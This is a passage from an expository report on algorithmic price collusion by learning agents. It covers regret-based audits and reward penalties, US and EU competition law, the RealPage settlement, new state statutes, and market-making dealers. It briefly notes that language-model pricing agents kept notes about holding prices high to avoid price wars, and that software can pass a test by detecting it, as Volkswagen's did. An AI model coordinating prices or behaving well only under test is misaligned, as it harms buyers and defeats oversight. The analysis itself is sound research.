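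In spontaneous coupling, both agents overlook a profitable price cut, and a developer can correct the mistake by changing how its agent learns, without a penalty or a competitive benchmark. But firms might not want to correct it. In the market that Asker and colleagues simulated, sellers whose agents update every price earn about 0.065 each per period, while sellers at the median price of 8.34 earn 3.17. A firm that made this change alone might gain at first, but if its rival followed, both would lose nearly all their profit.

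Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can be near the monopoly level without retaliation, even when both sellers are optimising. In their analysis, one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution. The other uses a learning algorithm with no swap regret, a stricter standard under which the learner could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. These strategies can form a Nash equilibrium in which, over a long run, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. The researchers suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

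Any seller that pursues profit would lower its price if a rival consistently undercut it. The learner would do the same, which is why consistent undercutting would be unprofitable for the random seller. An economist could call this a kind of threat, but then most competition would also count as a threat, and a penalty on it would produce the false positives described in the previous section.

Brown and MacKay argue that sellers with unequal software can charge high prices while still competing. Firms are generally allowed to use whatever market power they have, so on this view neither seller should be penalized for its conduct. The timing of price updates could be changed instead, although simultaneous updates made it easier for the agents in Conjeaud and colleagues' study to collude.

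Someone who cares only about outcomes can call all of these cases collusion and penalise the price itself, but that requires knowing the competitive price. For commitment, another measure is how much more a seller could have earned against its rival's prices. In the 20-price example, the learner charges 0.50 in nearly every round. The random seller earned 0.125 per round, but could have earned 0.45 by charging 0.45 against those prices. The random seller's developer can calculate this shortfall from both sellers' prices and that seller's profits, without knowing the competitive price or the learner's algorithm.

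## A test that one seller can pass alone

The random seller's shortfall is an example of regret. Hartline and colleagues use regret to define non-collusion for a single seller. Under their definition, a seller that approximately best-responds to its market is not colluding. If they are right, collusion can be tested one seller at a time, without a competitive benchmark or access to a rival's policy.

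### Measuring regret

Their measure is swap regret, which they also call calibrated regret. Over T periods it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ].

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have earned in that period at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example "charge 1.7 wherever I charged 1.9, and leave the rest alone". R is the average gain per period from the best such rule. A seller meets the definition if R approaches zero as the number of periods grows.

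In the two-price game, two sellers that always price high earn 3 each per round. Either could have earned 4 by replacing every high price with a low one, so its regret is 1. If both always price low, either would have earned 1 instead of 2 by switching to the high price, so the best rule changes nothing and regret is 0. A high price always earns the seller exactly 1 less than a low price would (3 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 2), so its regret equals the share of rounds in which it priced high.

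| Seller 1's policy | Seller 2's policy | Seller 1's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Grim trigger | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Always low | 1/T, which shrinks to 0 |
| Always high | Always high | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Always high | 1 |

Regret separates the first two rows, unlike a penalty based only on seller 1's policy, because what undercutting would have earned depends on the rival's prices. It doesn't distinguish two grim-trigger sellers from two that always price high, although only the first pair colludes in Harrington's sense. Hartline accepts this because, he argues, a seller that deliberately commits to a high price looks just like one that doesn't know better. He therefore defines competitive behaviour and counts both as uncompetitive.

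A seller can guarantee vanishing swap regret on its own. Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that runs a separate learning program for each price. The program for 1.9 looks for a single price that would have done better in the periods when the seller charged 1.9. The seller sets its price probabilities so that the chance of consulting each program equals the chance of charging that program's price. If no program can find a better replacement for its own price, no replacement rule can help the seller. With 15 prices in the logit duopoly and known demand, Hartline's bound puts regret below 0.035 after about 40,000 periods. Two sellers at the monopoly price have regret of about 0.07.

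### When every seller has low regret

Suppose a mediator picks a past period at random and privately tells each seller the price it charged then. If a seller would gain by charging a different price whenever it hears "1.9", it would also have gained by replacing every 1.9 in the record with that price, so its swap regret would be positive. If no seller has swap regret, none can gain by departing from the price it is told, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. The result applies to the record as a whole, so prices may cycle without ever settling.

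In the logit duopoly, the only correlated equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the Nash price, 1.473. If neither seller ever charges more than 1.925, then 1.66 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges. A seller without regret therefore stops charging more than 1.66. Once both sellers have stopped, the same reasoning lowers the limit to 1.55, then to 1.51, and eventually to 1.473. A similar argument rules out prices below 1.473.

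*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes the market as fully competitive when every seller uses a strategy without swap regret. That is too strong as a general statement, because two firms that always price high would also pass this test in the limited-capacity version of Harrington's game, where neither gains by undercutting.

The guarantee is stronger when sellers offer identical products and the cheapest takes the whole market. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* that two sellers with equal costs and no swap regret earn almost no profit. If prices move in steps of 1/k, each seller's expected profit is at most 1/k times demand at one step above cost. At higher prices, a seller could gain by lowering its price slightly.

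The result requires swap regret, not just the weaker standard of doing as well as the best single price. Maiti and colleagues prove that under the weaker standard, two sellers can each earn at least 3.4% of monopoly profit if demand never rises with price. For several common demand curves, they calculate a maximum of roughly 37%.

Sellers that pass the test may still learn from each other's prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that learning without swap regret sometimes makes this unavoidable. In their simplest example, conditions reverse halfway through the record. No single action would have made a profit overall, but a learner without swap regret has to switch actions and earns at least 0.25 per round. It has gained valuable information from its environment, which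 in a market includes its rivals' prices. They conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would outlaw software that optimises well, though they concede that their worst-case game may not be representative.

### Auditing the records

A regulator can calculate a seller's regret only if it knows how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues solve this by requiring the seller's software to choose its prices partly at random and log the probability of each one. Suppose the software charges 1.6 with probability 0.02 and sells to 45% of buyers when it does. The regulator records demand at 1.6 as 0.45/0.02 = 22.5 in those periods and as zero in all others. Over many periods, the average approaches 0.45, the true demand.

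The auditor doesn't need the rivals' prices or the program's code. Because the data come from actual sales, a program can't pass by behaving well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did with emissions tests.

The auditor may know only a range for the seller's cost. It calculates regret for every cost in the range and uses whichever gives the lowest figure, so the seller gets the benefit of the doubt. It then adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to accept. With k prices up to p̄, each charged with probability at least π, the test is reliable with confidence 1 − α once the number of periods reaches

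T = 8 × ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)².

The published theorem has 2 instead of 8, but the proof needs half the margin of error, which makes T four times larger.

Suppose the agent chooses from the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used, the highest of which is about 1.97, and charges each at least 1% of the time. With 95% confidence and r set to 0.035, so that joint monopoly pricing just fails, T is about 530 billion periods, or nearly 17,000 years at one price per second. This is a worst-case bound, and much shorter records might give a good estimate of regret. But the pass mark includes the same worst-case margin, so a competitive seller with a short record fails. The random pricing would also cost a competitive seller about 3% of its profit.

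Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the test needs a lot of data and is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. Their refinement drops the requirement that a seller use every price. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest demand that fits the data, which is the demand at the nearest lower price the seller used. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought. They prove that no test can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers whose regret doesn't vanish.

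The refinement helps a seller that avoids a few prices, but not one that hardly varies its price. A seller that always charges the Nash price of 1.473 sells to 47% of buyers. The auditor has to assume that it would also have sold to 47% at 1.97, for a profit of 0.457 instead of 0.223. The seller's measured regret is 0.23, about three times the true regret of a seller in a monopoly-price pair. The researchers think the seller should have to produce evidence that it is competing, so this seller would have to try other prices.

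The test also applies to a seller's record, not its software. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one will pass if it ends up using the competitive one. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of the data could avoid this, because the record contains only what the chosen program did.

### Regret as a reward penalty

Hartline and colleagues propose regret as a test for regulators, but a developer could also subtract it from an agent's reward. A simple version is

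r = π − λ × (B − π),

where π is now the period's profit and B is the most the seller could have earned in that period against its rival's actual price. If prices are steady, the average of B − π is the swap regret.

The developer is in a better position than the regulator because it usually knows its client's cost. It still has to estimate demand at other prices, but it doesn't need the rival's cost, the rival's policy or the competitive benchmark.

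In the two-price game, B − π is 1 whenever the seller prices high, so the penalty works exactly like the earlier charge x on high prices. With δ = 0.95, any λ above 0.9 makes a seller undercut a grim-trigger rival. For example, with λ = 1, staying high is worth (3 − 1)/0.05 = 40 and undercutting is worth 42. The earlier charge required the developer to know which price was too high, whereas this penalty is calculated from the profits. A Q-learning agent can also learn from it, because the penalty depends on the price charged today.

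This contradicts the claim that no penalty in one agent's reward can stop collusion without a benchmark. It is only a calculation, though, because Hartline and colleagues did not train agents with such a penalty. In the logit duopoly, the penalty also gets weaker as the collusive price approaches the Nash price. Breaking grim trigger at the monopoly price takes a λ of about 1.4. At a price of 1.6, where the sellers still collect 43% of the extra profit, it takes about 9. Regret at 1.6 is only 0.005, because a seller's profit changes very little near its best reply. Even with λ = 10, grim trigger could sustain a price of about 1.59.

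The simple version also penalizes an agent for failing to predict its rival's price. A learner that charges 0.50 against the random rival from the previous section has no swap regret, since it could not have known what the rival would draw. Knowing the draw would have earned it about 0.21 more per round, and the simple penalty counts that as a shortfall. True swap regret doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the whole record. One more price barely changes the average, so the agent would struggle to learn which prices had caused the penalty.

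### Sellers that sacrifice profit for other reasons

A large λ pushes the agent toward its best reply in the current period. This discourages collusion, but it also discourages giving up profit today for lawful reasons. Suppose a new seller in the logit duopoly charges an introductory price of 1.2 while its rival charges 1.473. It earns 0.145 per period instead of 0.223, so its regret is 0.078, slightly more than that of a seller in a monopoly-price pair. The regret formula treats later demand as fixed, so it leaves out the value of customers who come back.

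A short promotion has little effect on a long audit. One that lasts for a tenth of the record adds less than 0.01 to average regret. A shop that permanently sells one product cheaply to attract customers for others would keep failing the audit unless the auditor counted the profit on those other products. A reward penalty applied in every period would discourage even the short promotion.

A different error arises when costs change, because the audit assumes that a seller's cost is fixed. Suppose both sellers have a cost of 1 in half the periods and 1.4 in the other half, and always charge the Nash price. An auditor looking for one cost to explain all of a seller's prices would settle on about 1.2 and find regret of 0.011. That is twice the regret of two sellers who have steady costs and collude at a price of 1.6. A developer can avoid this error by using its client's actual cost in each period.

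Honest mistakes also count as regret, including those that benefit buyers. Garra's agents with the sales prompt charged less than the Nash price on average and could fail the test for charging too little. Hartline and colleagues reply that firms use pricing software to maximise profit and that good optimising algorithms are easy to obtain, so a firm has no reasonable business purpose for using a bad one. This answer is fair for a large online retailer but weaker for a seller with few sales, which may not have enough data to optimise well or to prove that it has done so.

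By design, an algorithm that anticipates its rivals' reactions fails the test. Some algorithms minimise policy regret, which compares an agent's profit with what it would have earned under another policy after its rivals had reacted. Hartline and colleagues point out that these algorithms can reach outcomes in which sellers aren't best-responding period by period, which they regard as collusion. That is defensible for foresight about rivals, but the formula also rules out foresight about customers.

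### When only one seller complies

A seller can pass the test alone, but that isn't enough to make the market competitive. A rival that commits to high prices can make high prices the compliant seller's best reply, as the previous section described. Maiti and colleagues show that high prices can persist even if the other seller meets the weaker standard of earning as much as it would have with its best single price. When three or more sellers have equal costs and offer an identical product, two sellers without swap regret are enough to bring the price down, but in a market with only two sellers, both have to comply.

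One compliant seller still limits the damage. Hartline reviews a proof that a rival facing a learner without swap regret can't earn more in the long run than it could by openly committing to its best strategy. In the logit duopoly, the best fixed price to commit to is about 1.64 and earns 0.237 per period, much less than the 0.337 from full collusion.

Hartline and colleagues reply that an audit of every seller would catch the rival, since the rival's own regret doesn't vanish. But in the logit duopoly, a seller that commits to a price of 1.64 has regret of only about 0.017 and would pass the audit described above. A threshold strict enough to fail it would need about 17 times as much data. Auditing every seller also requires a regulator, because a developer can't audit its client's competitors.

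### Collusive prices that fit a higher cost

A seller can also pass because its collusive price would be competitive if its cost were higher. Suppose two sellers in the logit duopoly have costs of 1 and charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Their regret depends on what cost the auditor assumes:

| Assumed cost | Most profitable price against 1.925 | Regret at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true cost) | 1.66 | 0.07 |
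| 1.2 | 1.75 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 1.85 | 0.005 |
| 1.53 | 1.925 | 0 |

Measured regret falls by more than half if the auditor can't rule out a cost of 1.2, and both sellers pass with zero regret if it can't rule out 1.53.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with learning agents. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used a simple form of Q-learning without memory for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable correlated equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

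These comparisons leave out the formal margin of error. If the agents spread their random choices evenly over the 19 prices, that margin would be about 150 after a million rounds, while the first seller earned 0.169 per round. No seller could have passed the full test, which includes the margin.

Hartline and colleagues reply that human sellers can already act as though their costs were higher, or as though they lacked information that would lead them to charge less. They aim only to reduce the new problem of algorithmic collusion to this old one. In the later paper, they add that investigators could narrow the range of plausible costs by studying the particular market.

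The earlier proposal to log the costs that sellers enter would have worked in the researchers' simulation, where the software had the correct costs and still reached high prices. It wouldn't work if a seller entered a false cost, which the researchers treat as deception by the seller rather than algorithmic collusion. A reward penalty based on regret would have the same weakness. If the client gave its developer an inflated cost like the one in DAF's internal records, the agent would learn to charge too much and incur no penalty.

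## How competition law handles the same difficulty

Long before anyone trained a pricing agent, judges had to deal with rivals who reached high prices without talking to each other. American courts have mostly declined to punish these sellers, partly because the courts could not work out what to order them to do instead.

### Parallel prices and agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts now treat all three as forms of agreement. An agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken, but it requires a shared state of mind. Harrington quotes the Supreme Court's phrases for this, including "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme."

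Sellers in a concentrated market may all charge high prices simply because each expects the others to do so. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism or tacit collusion. In Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco (1993), the Supreme Court described it as a way for firms to share monopoly power by recognising their common interests, and said it was "not in itself unlawful." The law was once less settled, and Hartline and colleagues point to rulings from 1939 and 1946 that found illegal collusion without any explicit agreement.

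Two later cases show how much the rule permits. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories after a change in the law allowed them to compete. The Supreme Court thought the former monopolists might just be "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing," and held that a complaint needs more than parallel conduct to proceed. In the Text Messaging case (2015), appeals court judge Richard Posner wrote that a firm may raise its price while counting on its competitors to follow and fearing the consequences if they don't, as long as it doesn't communicate with them about it.

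Posner's statement seems to cover the language-model agents that kept notes about avoiding price wars. When an agent writes that it plans to hold its price because its rival will probably do the same, it is describing conduct that is lawful for a human manager.

Courts will infer an agreement from parallel prices if there is further evidence that the firms weren't acting independently. Lawyers call such evidence a plus factor. Plus factors can include conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, but Harrington finds that successful cases almost always involve some sign of communication. In September 1974, a Maryland estate agent told nine leading competitors at a dinner party that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7%. Several of them did the same over the following months, and a court convicted them.

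Public statements can also be evidence of an agreement. A group of oil companies announced cuts in their wholesale discounts in press releases, and their executives testified that they hoped competitors would follow. An appeals court held that a jury could infer an agreement from the announcements and the parallel prices together. It mattered that competitors heard quickly, because a company that led a price increase lost sales until others followed. Standard Oil calculated that its sales fell by over 19% on average within a week of leading one.

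Very unlikely coincidences can substitute for direct evidence of communication. If several firms submit identical secret bids for a made-to-order product with no standard price, a court may conclude that they talked.

Harrington argues that independently trained agents fall outside section 1. They affect each other only through prices and other ordinary market data, which courts don't accept as communication. The firms' managers never reached an understanding, because none of them foresaw what the software would do. He also doubts that a court would find that the programs themselves had reached one. Similarly, the US Department of Justice said in 2017 that firms that independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable, even if this makes their prices more interdependent.

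### Ordering a seller to ignore its rivals

The best-known defence of the rule comes from Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. He argued in a 1962 article that a seller with only a few rivals can't price rationally without considering how they will react. A court that found such a seller guilty would have to tell it what to do differently. An order to ignore its rivals would require it to act irrationally, and an order to charge a competitive price would make the court a price regulator. Turner thought breaking up the firms made more sense.

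Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute (1988) that interdependent pricing is undesirable, but that courts tolerate it because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy."

Posner had disagreed with Turner in a 1969 article. He argued that firms choose to collude tacitly and will stop if they expect a large enough penalty. A fine would therefore be enough, as it is when firms collude openly, and a court wouldn't need to tell them what price to charge. Posner compared a price increase to an offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices. As a judge in 2002, he still thought the wording of the Sherman Act was broad enough to cover tacit collusion, but acknowledged that courts generally required proof of an express agreement. He abandoned the position in 2015.

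Posner's early argument has the same logic as a reward penalty. In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, charging a seller more than 0.9 per period for setting the high price makes it undercut a grim-trigger rival. If a court had a 10% chance of detecting the high price in each period, a fine of more than 9 would have the same effect. But Posner's fine, like the penalty, requires someone to decide which prices to punish, so it answers Turner's objection about remedies without making collusion easier to identify.

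Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, developed the case for sanctions against coordinated pricing in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He points out that the law punishes communication because it helps firms coordinate their prices, yet permits the coordination itself if they don't communicate. This favours sellers in the most concentrated markets, where coordination is easiest and may do the most harm. He wants courts to look for coordinated pricing directly in market evidence and set penalties high enough to deter it. Software strengthens his argument because it may allow more sellers to coordinate without communicating.

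Harrington accepts that communication is a poor definition of collusion but defends it as evidence. Competing firms seldom need to tell each other their prices, so a ban on doing so hardly restricts them. A rule based on prices alone would mistakenly punish more competing firms, and some would change lawful conduct to avoid suspicion, as in the example of staggered price cuts. He makes an exception for firms that admit to conscious parallelism. He thinks they have violated section 1, because their admission removes the risk of punishing a competitor by mistake.

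Turner's objection is weaker for software. A developer can make an agent ignore its rivals' future reactions by setting its discount factor to zero, and an investigator can check the setting. But ordering developers to do this might not lower prices. In simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, many agents that optimized only current profit still settled on prices far above the competitive level because they had learned badly.

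### Intelligent adaptation in Europe

European law reaches a similar result through Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits both anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices," in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without quite reaching an agreement. In Suiker Unie (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court of Justice held that every firm must decide its own policy independently. A firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that has the aim or effect of influencing their conduct or revealing its own plans.

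The Wood Pulp judgment of 1993 shows how hard it is to infer contact between competitors from their prices. The European Commission had fined producers that announced their prices each quarter and charged similar amounts. The European Court of Justice said that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. It appointed its own economic experts, decided that the structure and transparency of the market could explain the prices, and annulled the Commission's main findings.

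A pricing agent that responds to its rivals' posted prices would probably count as adapting intelligently, even if it punishes price cuts. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a firm is responsible for its algorithm just as it is for an employee under its control. A firm therefore can't blame its software for an infringement, but this rule matters only if there is an infringement. UK law uses the same concepts of agreement and concerted practice, so it leaves much the same gap.

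### A ban on certain pricing algorithms

Harrington's proposal would close the gap by dropping the requirement of an agreement. The law would prohibit pricing algorithms of specified types or with specified properties, whether or not anyone had communicated. The prohibition would be per se, so a court wouldn't need evidence of the algorithm's effect on prices in the particular case.

One way an investigator could check for a prohibited property is static testing, which means reading the program without running it. This works best for software that calculates its price from an estimate of demand, but it can also work for a small Q-table, such as the eight-entry table in the two-price game. If the high price has the larger entry after both sellers priced high, and the low price has the larger entry in the other three states, the agent is using grim trigger.

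Dynamic testing means feeding invented market conditions into the program and recording the prices it sets. An investigator would need this for neural networks, because they can learn little from reading the code. The number of possible inputs makes such testing difficult. Harrington thinks a representative sample might be enough if the inputs differ only in rivals' prices. Hartline and colleagues are more sceptical, because the program may face market conditions that no investigator thought to test. A learning agent may also have changed since it set the prices that aroused suspicion.

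To decide which algorithms to prohibit, Harrington uses the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(prohibited | collusive) / P(prohibited | competitive).

A rule's likelihood ratio is the chance that it catches a collusive algorithm divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. A ratio of 1 means the rule does not distinguish between them. If every collusive algorithm used grim trigger and every competitive one always charged its best reply, a ban on cutting the price after a rival's cut would catch them all, so its ratio would be 1.

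Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pricing programs in use are collusive and lawmakers are considering three rules. The catch rates are invented.

| Rule | Collusive programs caught | Competitive programs caught | Likelihood ratio | Collusive programs missed | Competitive programs banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Moderate | 60% | 3% | 20 | 40 | 27 |
| Broad | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 5 | 360 |

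If missing a collusive program does five times as much harm as banning a competitive one, the total harm from errors is 451 for the narrow rule, 227 for the moderate rule and 385 for the broad rule. The moderate rule is best, although the narrow rule has a much higher likelihood ratio. Harrington therefore treats a reasonably high ratio as a guide and doesn't recommend maximising it. If missing a collusive program did more than about 9.5 times as much harm as banning a competitive one, the broad rule would be best.

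The choice also depends on how common collusion is. If 100 of the 1,000 programs are collusive, 69% of the programs the moderate rule catches are collusive. If only 10 were collusive, that figure would fall to 17%, and the narrow rule would have a slightly lower error cost than the moderate one (46 against 50). Nobody knows how many real pricing programs are collusive, so a high likelihood ratio would not by itself justify a ban.

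Harrington suggests estimating the catch rates in simulated markets. Researchers would let learning algorithms compete, look for properties that appear when prices are high but not when they are competitive, and run the market again with those properties forbidden. The CURB experiments come close to the last step by penalising retaliation and measuring the effect on prices. But costs and demand were fixed in those experiments, so they could not show how often the penalty would catch a competitor responding to changes in either.

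The ban would also need a legal basis. Harrington suggests section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. In cartel cases, the FTC has mainly used it against firms that invited a rival to collude when there was no evidence that the rival accepted. Under the FTC's 2015 guidelines, which Harrington was working from, the commission would have had to weigh an algorithm's harm against its benefits. This is slower than a per se ban but would avoid some false positives.

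### RealPage

The most prominent American case about pricing software concerned an alleged agreement between competitors rather than emergent collusion. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords agreed to share confidential data through the software, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and to use it to align their rents. The software also had "guardrails," rules that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted. The department said that RealPage and its customers knew what the software was designed to do and talked about a rising tide lifting all ships.

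RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina was continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

The settlement mostly restricts what data RealPage can use. With limited exceptions, the software can't use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own limits. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

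These terms would not have stopped the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues, who used only their own records and prices that a rival could see on a public website. A later proposed settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge extends the data restrictions to the company's own software, which may not rely on competitors' nonpublic data or set price floors based on competitors' information, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. The ban on price floors might restrict some strategies an independent agent could learn, but the settlement binds only one company.

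### New statutes and guidance

California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 through AB 325. An early draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but lawmakers dropped the ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The final text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, covers any "common pricing algorithm," meaning a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends.

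The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) says that the law applies to public as well as private data but not to a firm's own proprietary software. Two sellers that give the same commercial language model their rivals' posted prices might therefore be using a common pricing algorithm. However, they wouldn't break this law without a conspiracy or coercion, so it doesn't cover emergent collusion as such.

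AB 325 may matter more for how cases begin. A plaintiff suing under California's antitrust law no longer has to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith point out in *AB 325 and SB 763* that this applies to all collusion claims under that law, not just those about software. More cases should reach discovery, where the parties must hand over documents and perhaps code. But a plaintiff who then found two independently trained agents and no conspiracy would still lose.

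New York's law covers only residential rents, but its wording may go further. The law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), took effect on 15 December 2025. It applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes the data, and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord that knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents based on these recommendations is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even without proof of a meeting of minds.

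The text of New York's law doesn't distinguish public from private data, or shared software from a landlord's own. Read literally, it could cover an independently trained agent that collects rivals' advertised rents from websites. A court might instead decide that data come "from" landlords only if the landlords supply them, which would limit the law to arrangements like RealPage's. On the literal reading, New York comes close to banning the use of rivals' prices, with the drawbacks described earlier for sellers that need those prices to compete.

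Federal enforcement still depends on what competitors understood. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports a speech in which Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that criminal charges are possible when competitors use the same pricing tool, understand that their confidential data will help set each other's prices, and take part on that basis. Sellers whose agents learned separately from public prices have no such understanding.

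There may eventually be more official guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) lists algorithmic pricing among the topics. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

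| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach independently trained agents that use public prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | No, on Harrington's reading |
| EU and UK law | An agreement or concerted practice | Probably not without some form of contact |
| RealPage settlement | Compliance by RealPage with limits on data and software features | No |
| California's AB 325 | A shared algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion | No |
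| New York's rent law | Software that processes data from two or more landlords, used knowingly or recklessly | Possibly, for rents |
| Harrington's proposal | A prohibited property in the algorithm | Yes |

### Evidence from every seller

A court can obtain evidence that the developer of one agent lacks, such as the rival's program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso needed both agents' policies to test whether the agents' responses deterred price cuts. A court with power over both sellers could order them to hand over their software and have an expert run the same test, if the sellers had kept the versions in use at the time. It could also demand both sellers' cost records, although the trucks litigation shows that these may not establish what the competitive price would have been.

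A court doesn't have to decide in advance exactly what will count as evidence, either. The oil companies' press releases were weak evidence until executives explained why they had issued them. Designers have to define the trigger for a reward penalty before training begins, and the penalty applies the same formula to a price cut that follows a fall in costs as to one that punishes a rival. In court, the seller can produce invoices to show that its costs fell. Like a court, the audit based on swap regret examines a long record after the fact, but it reduces that record to a single number for each seller.

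Judges can also impose remedies on several sellers at once. They could limit what data the sellers' software uses or how often it updates prices. The developer of one agent can change only its own client's software.

The disadvantage is delay, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a fine 100 periods away only 0.6% of its full weight. The agent will ignore the fine altogether if it isn't in the reward. Legal penalties therefore have to work through the managers who choose the software. Harrington argues that a clearly defined prohibited property would help these managers, because they could have the software test itself regularly and reject any pricing rule that failed. Under a standard that weighs all the evidence afterwards, they would have to guess how a court would judge prices their agent hasn't yet set. Garra's expected-damages penalty puts such a guess into the agent's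 reward, which is why it needed an estimate of the competitive price.

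## Trading and market-making agents

Learning agents also trade securities. They can act thousands of times a day and must obey market abuse rules as well as competition law. A dealer may overcharge its customers by quoting too wide a spread between its buying and selling prices. An investor with valuable information may profit by holding back when trading on it, if others with the same information also hold back.

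### What the competitive spread depends on

A market maker, or dealer, offers to buy a security at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a higher price, the ask. Customers pay the difference, called the bid-ask spread, to trade immediately. The spread has to compensate the dealer for two risks. Adverse selection is the risk that the customer knows more than the dealer about what the security is worth. Inventory risk is the risk that the price moves against the dealer while it holds securities it has bought or owes securities it has sold.

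In a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, adverse selection creates a spread even when dealers make no profit. Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and buys or sells accordingly, while the others buy or sell at random. A buy order then arrives 60% of the time if the share is worth $101 and 40% of the time if it is worth $99. When a customer wants to buy, the share is therefore worth 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 99 = $100.20 on average, and competing dealers ask that price. By the same reasoning, they bid $99.80.

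| Situation | Competitive bid | Competitive ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer in five is informed | 99.80 | 100.20 | 0.40 |
| Two customers in five are informed | 99.60 | 100.40 | 0.80 |
| One in five is informed, but the share is worth $98 or $102 | 99.60 | 100.40 | 0.80 |
| As in the first row, plus $0.10 per share for inventory risk | 99.70 | 100.30 | 0.60 |
| As in the first row, just after a customer has bought | 100.00 | 100.38 | 0.38 |

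If dealers in the first market colluded on quotes of $99.60 and $100.40, they would earn $0.20 on every share. Competing dealers in the second and third markets would quote the same prices and earn nothing. A dealer knows its own inventory, but it can't see how many of its customers are informed or how much stock its rivals hold.

*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) reaches a similar result for a market where the customer always knows the value and always trades. The competitive spread is proportional to the standard deviation of the value, for a given shape of distribution. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between $99 and $101, the spread is $1, and doubling the range doubles the spread. A spread can therefore widen sharply without collusion or any increase in informed trading.

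### Market makers that learn

In *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, Cont and Xiong (2023) simulated dealers that learn what prices to quote. Customers ask every dealer for a price, and a dealer's chance of winning the trade depends on all the quotes. Each dealer earns its spread minus a running cost for the inventory it holds. Its strategy sets a bid and an ask for each level of inventory.

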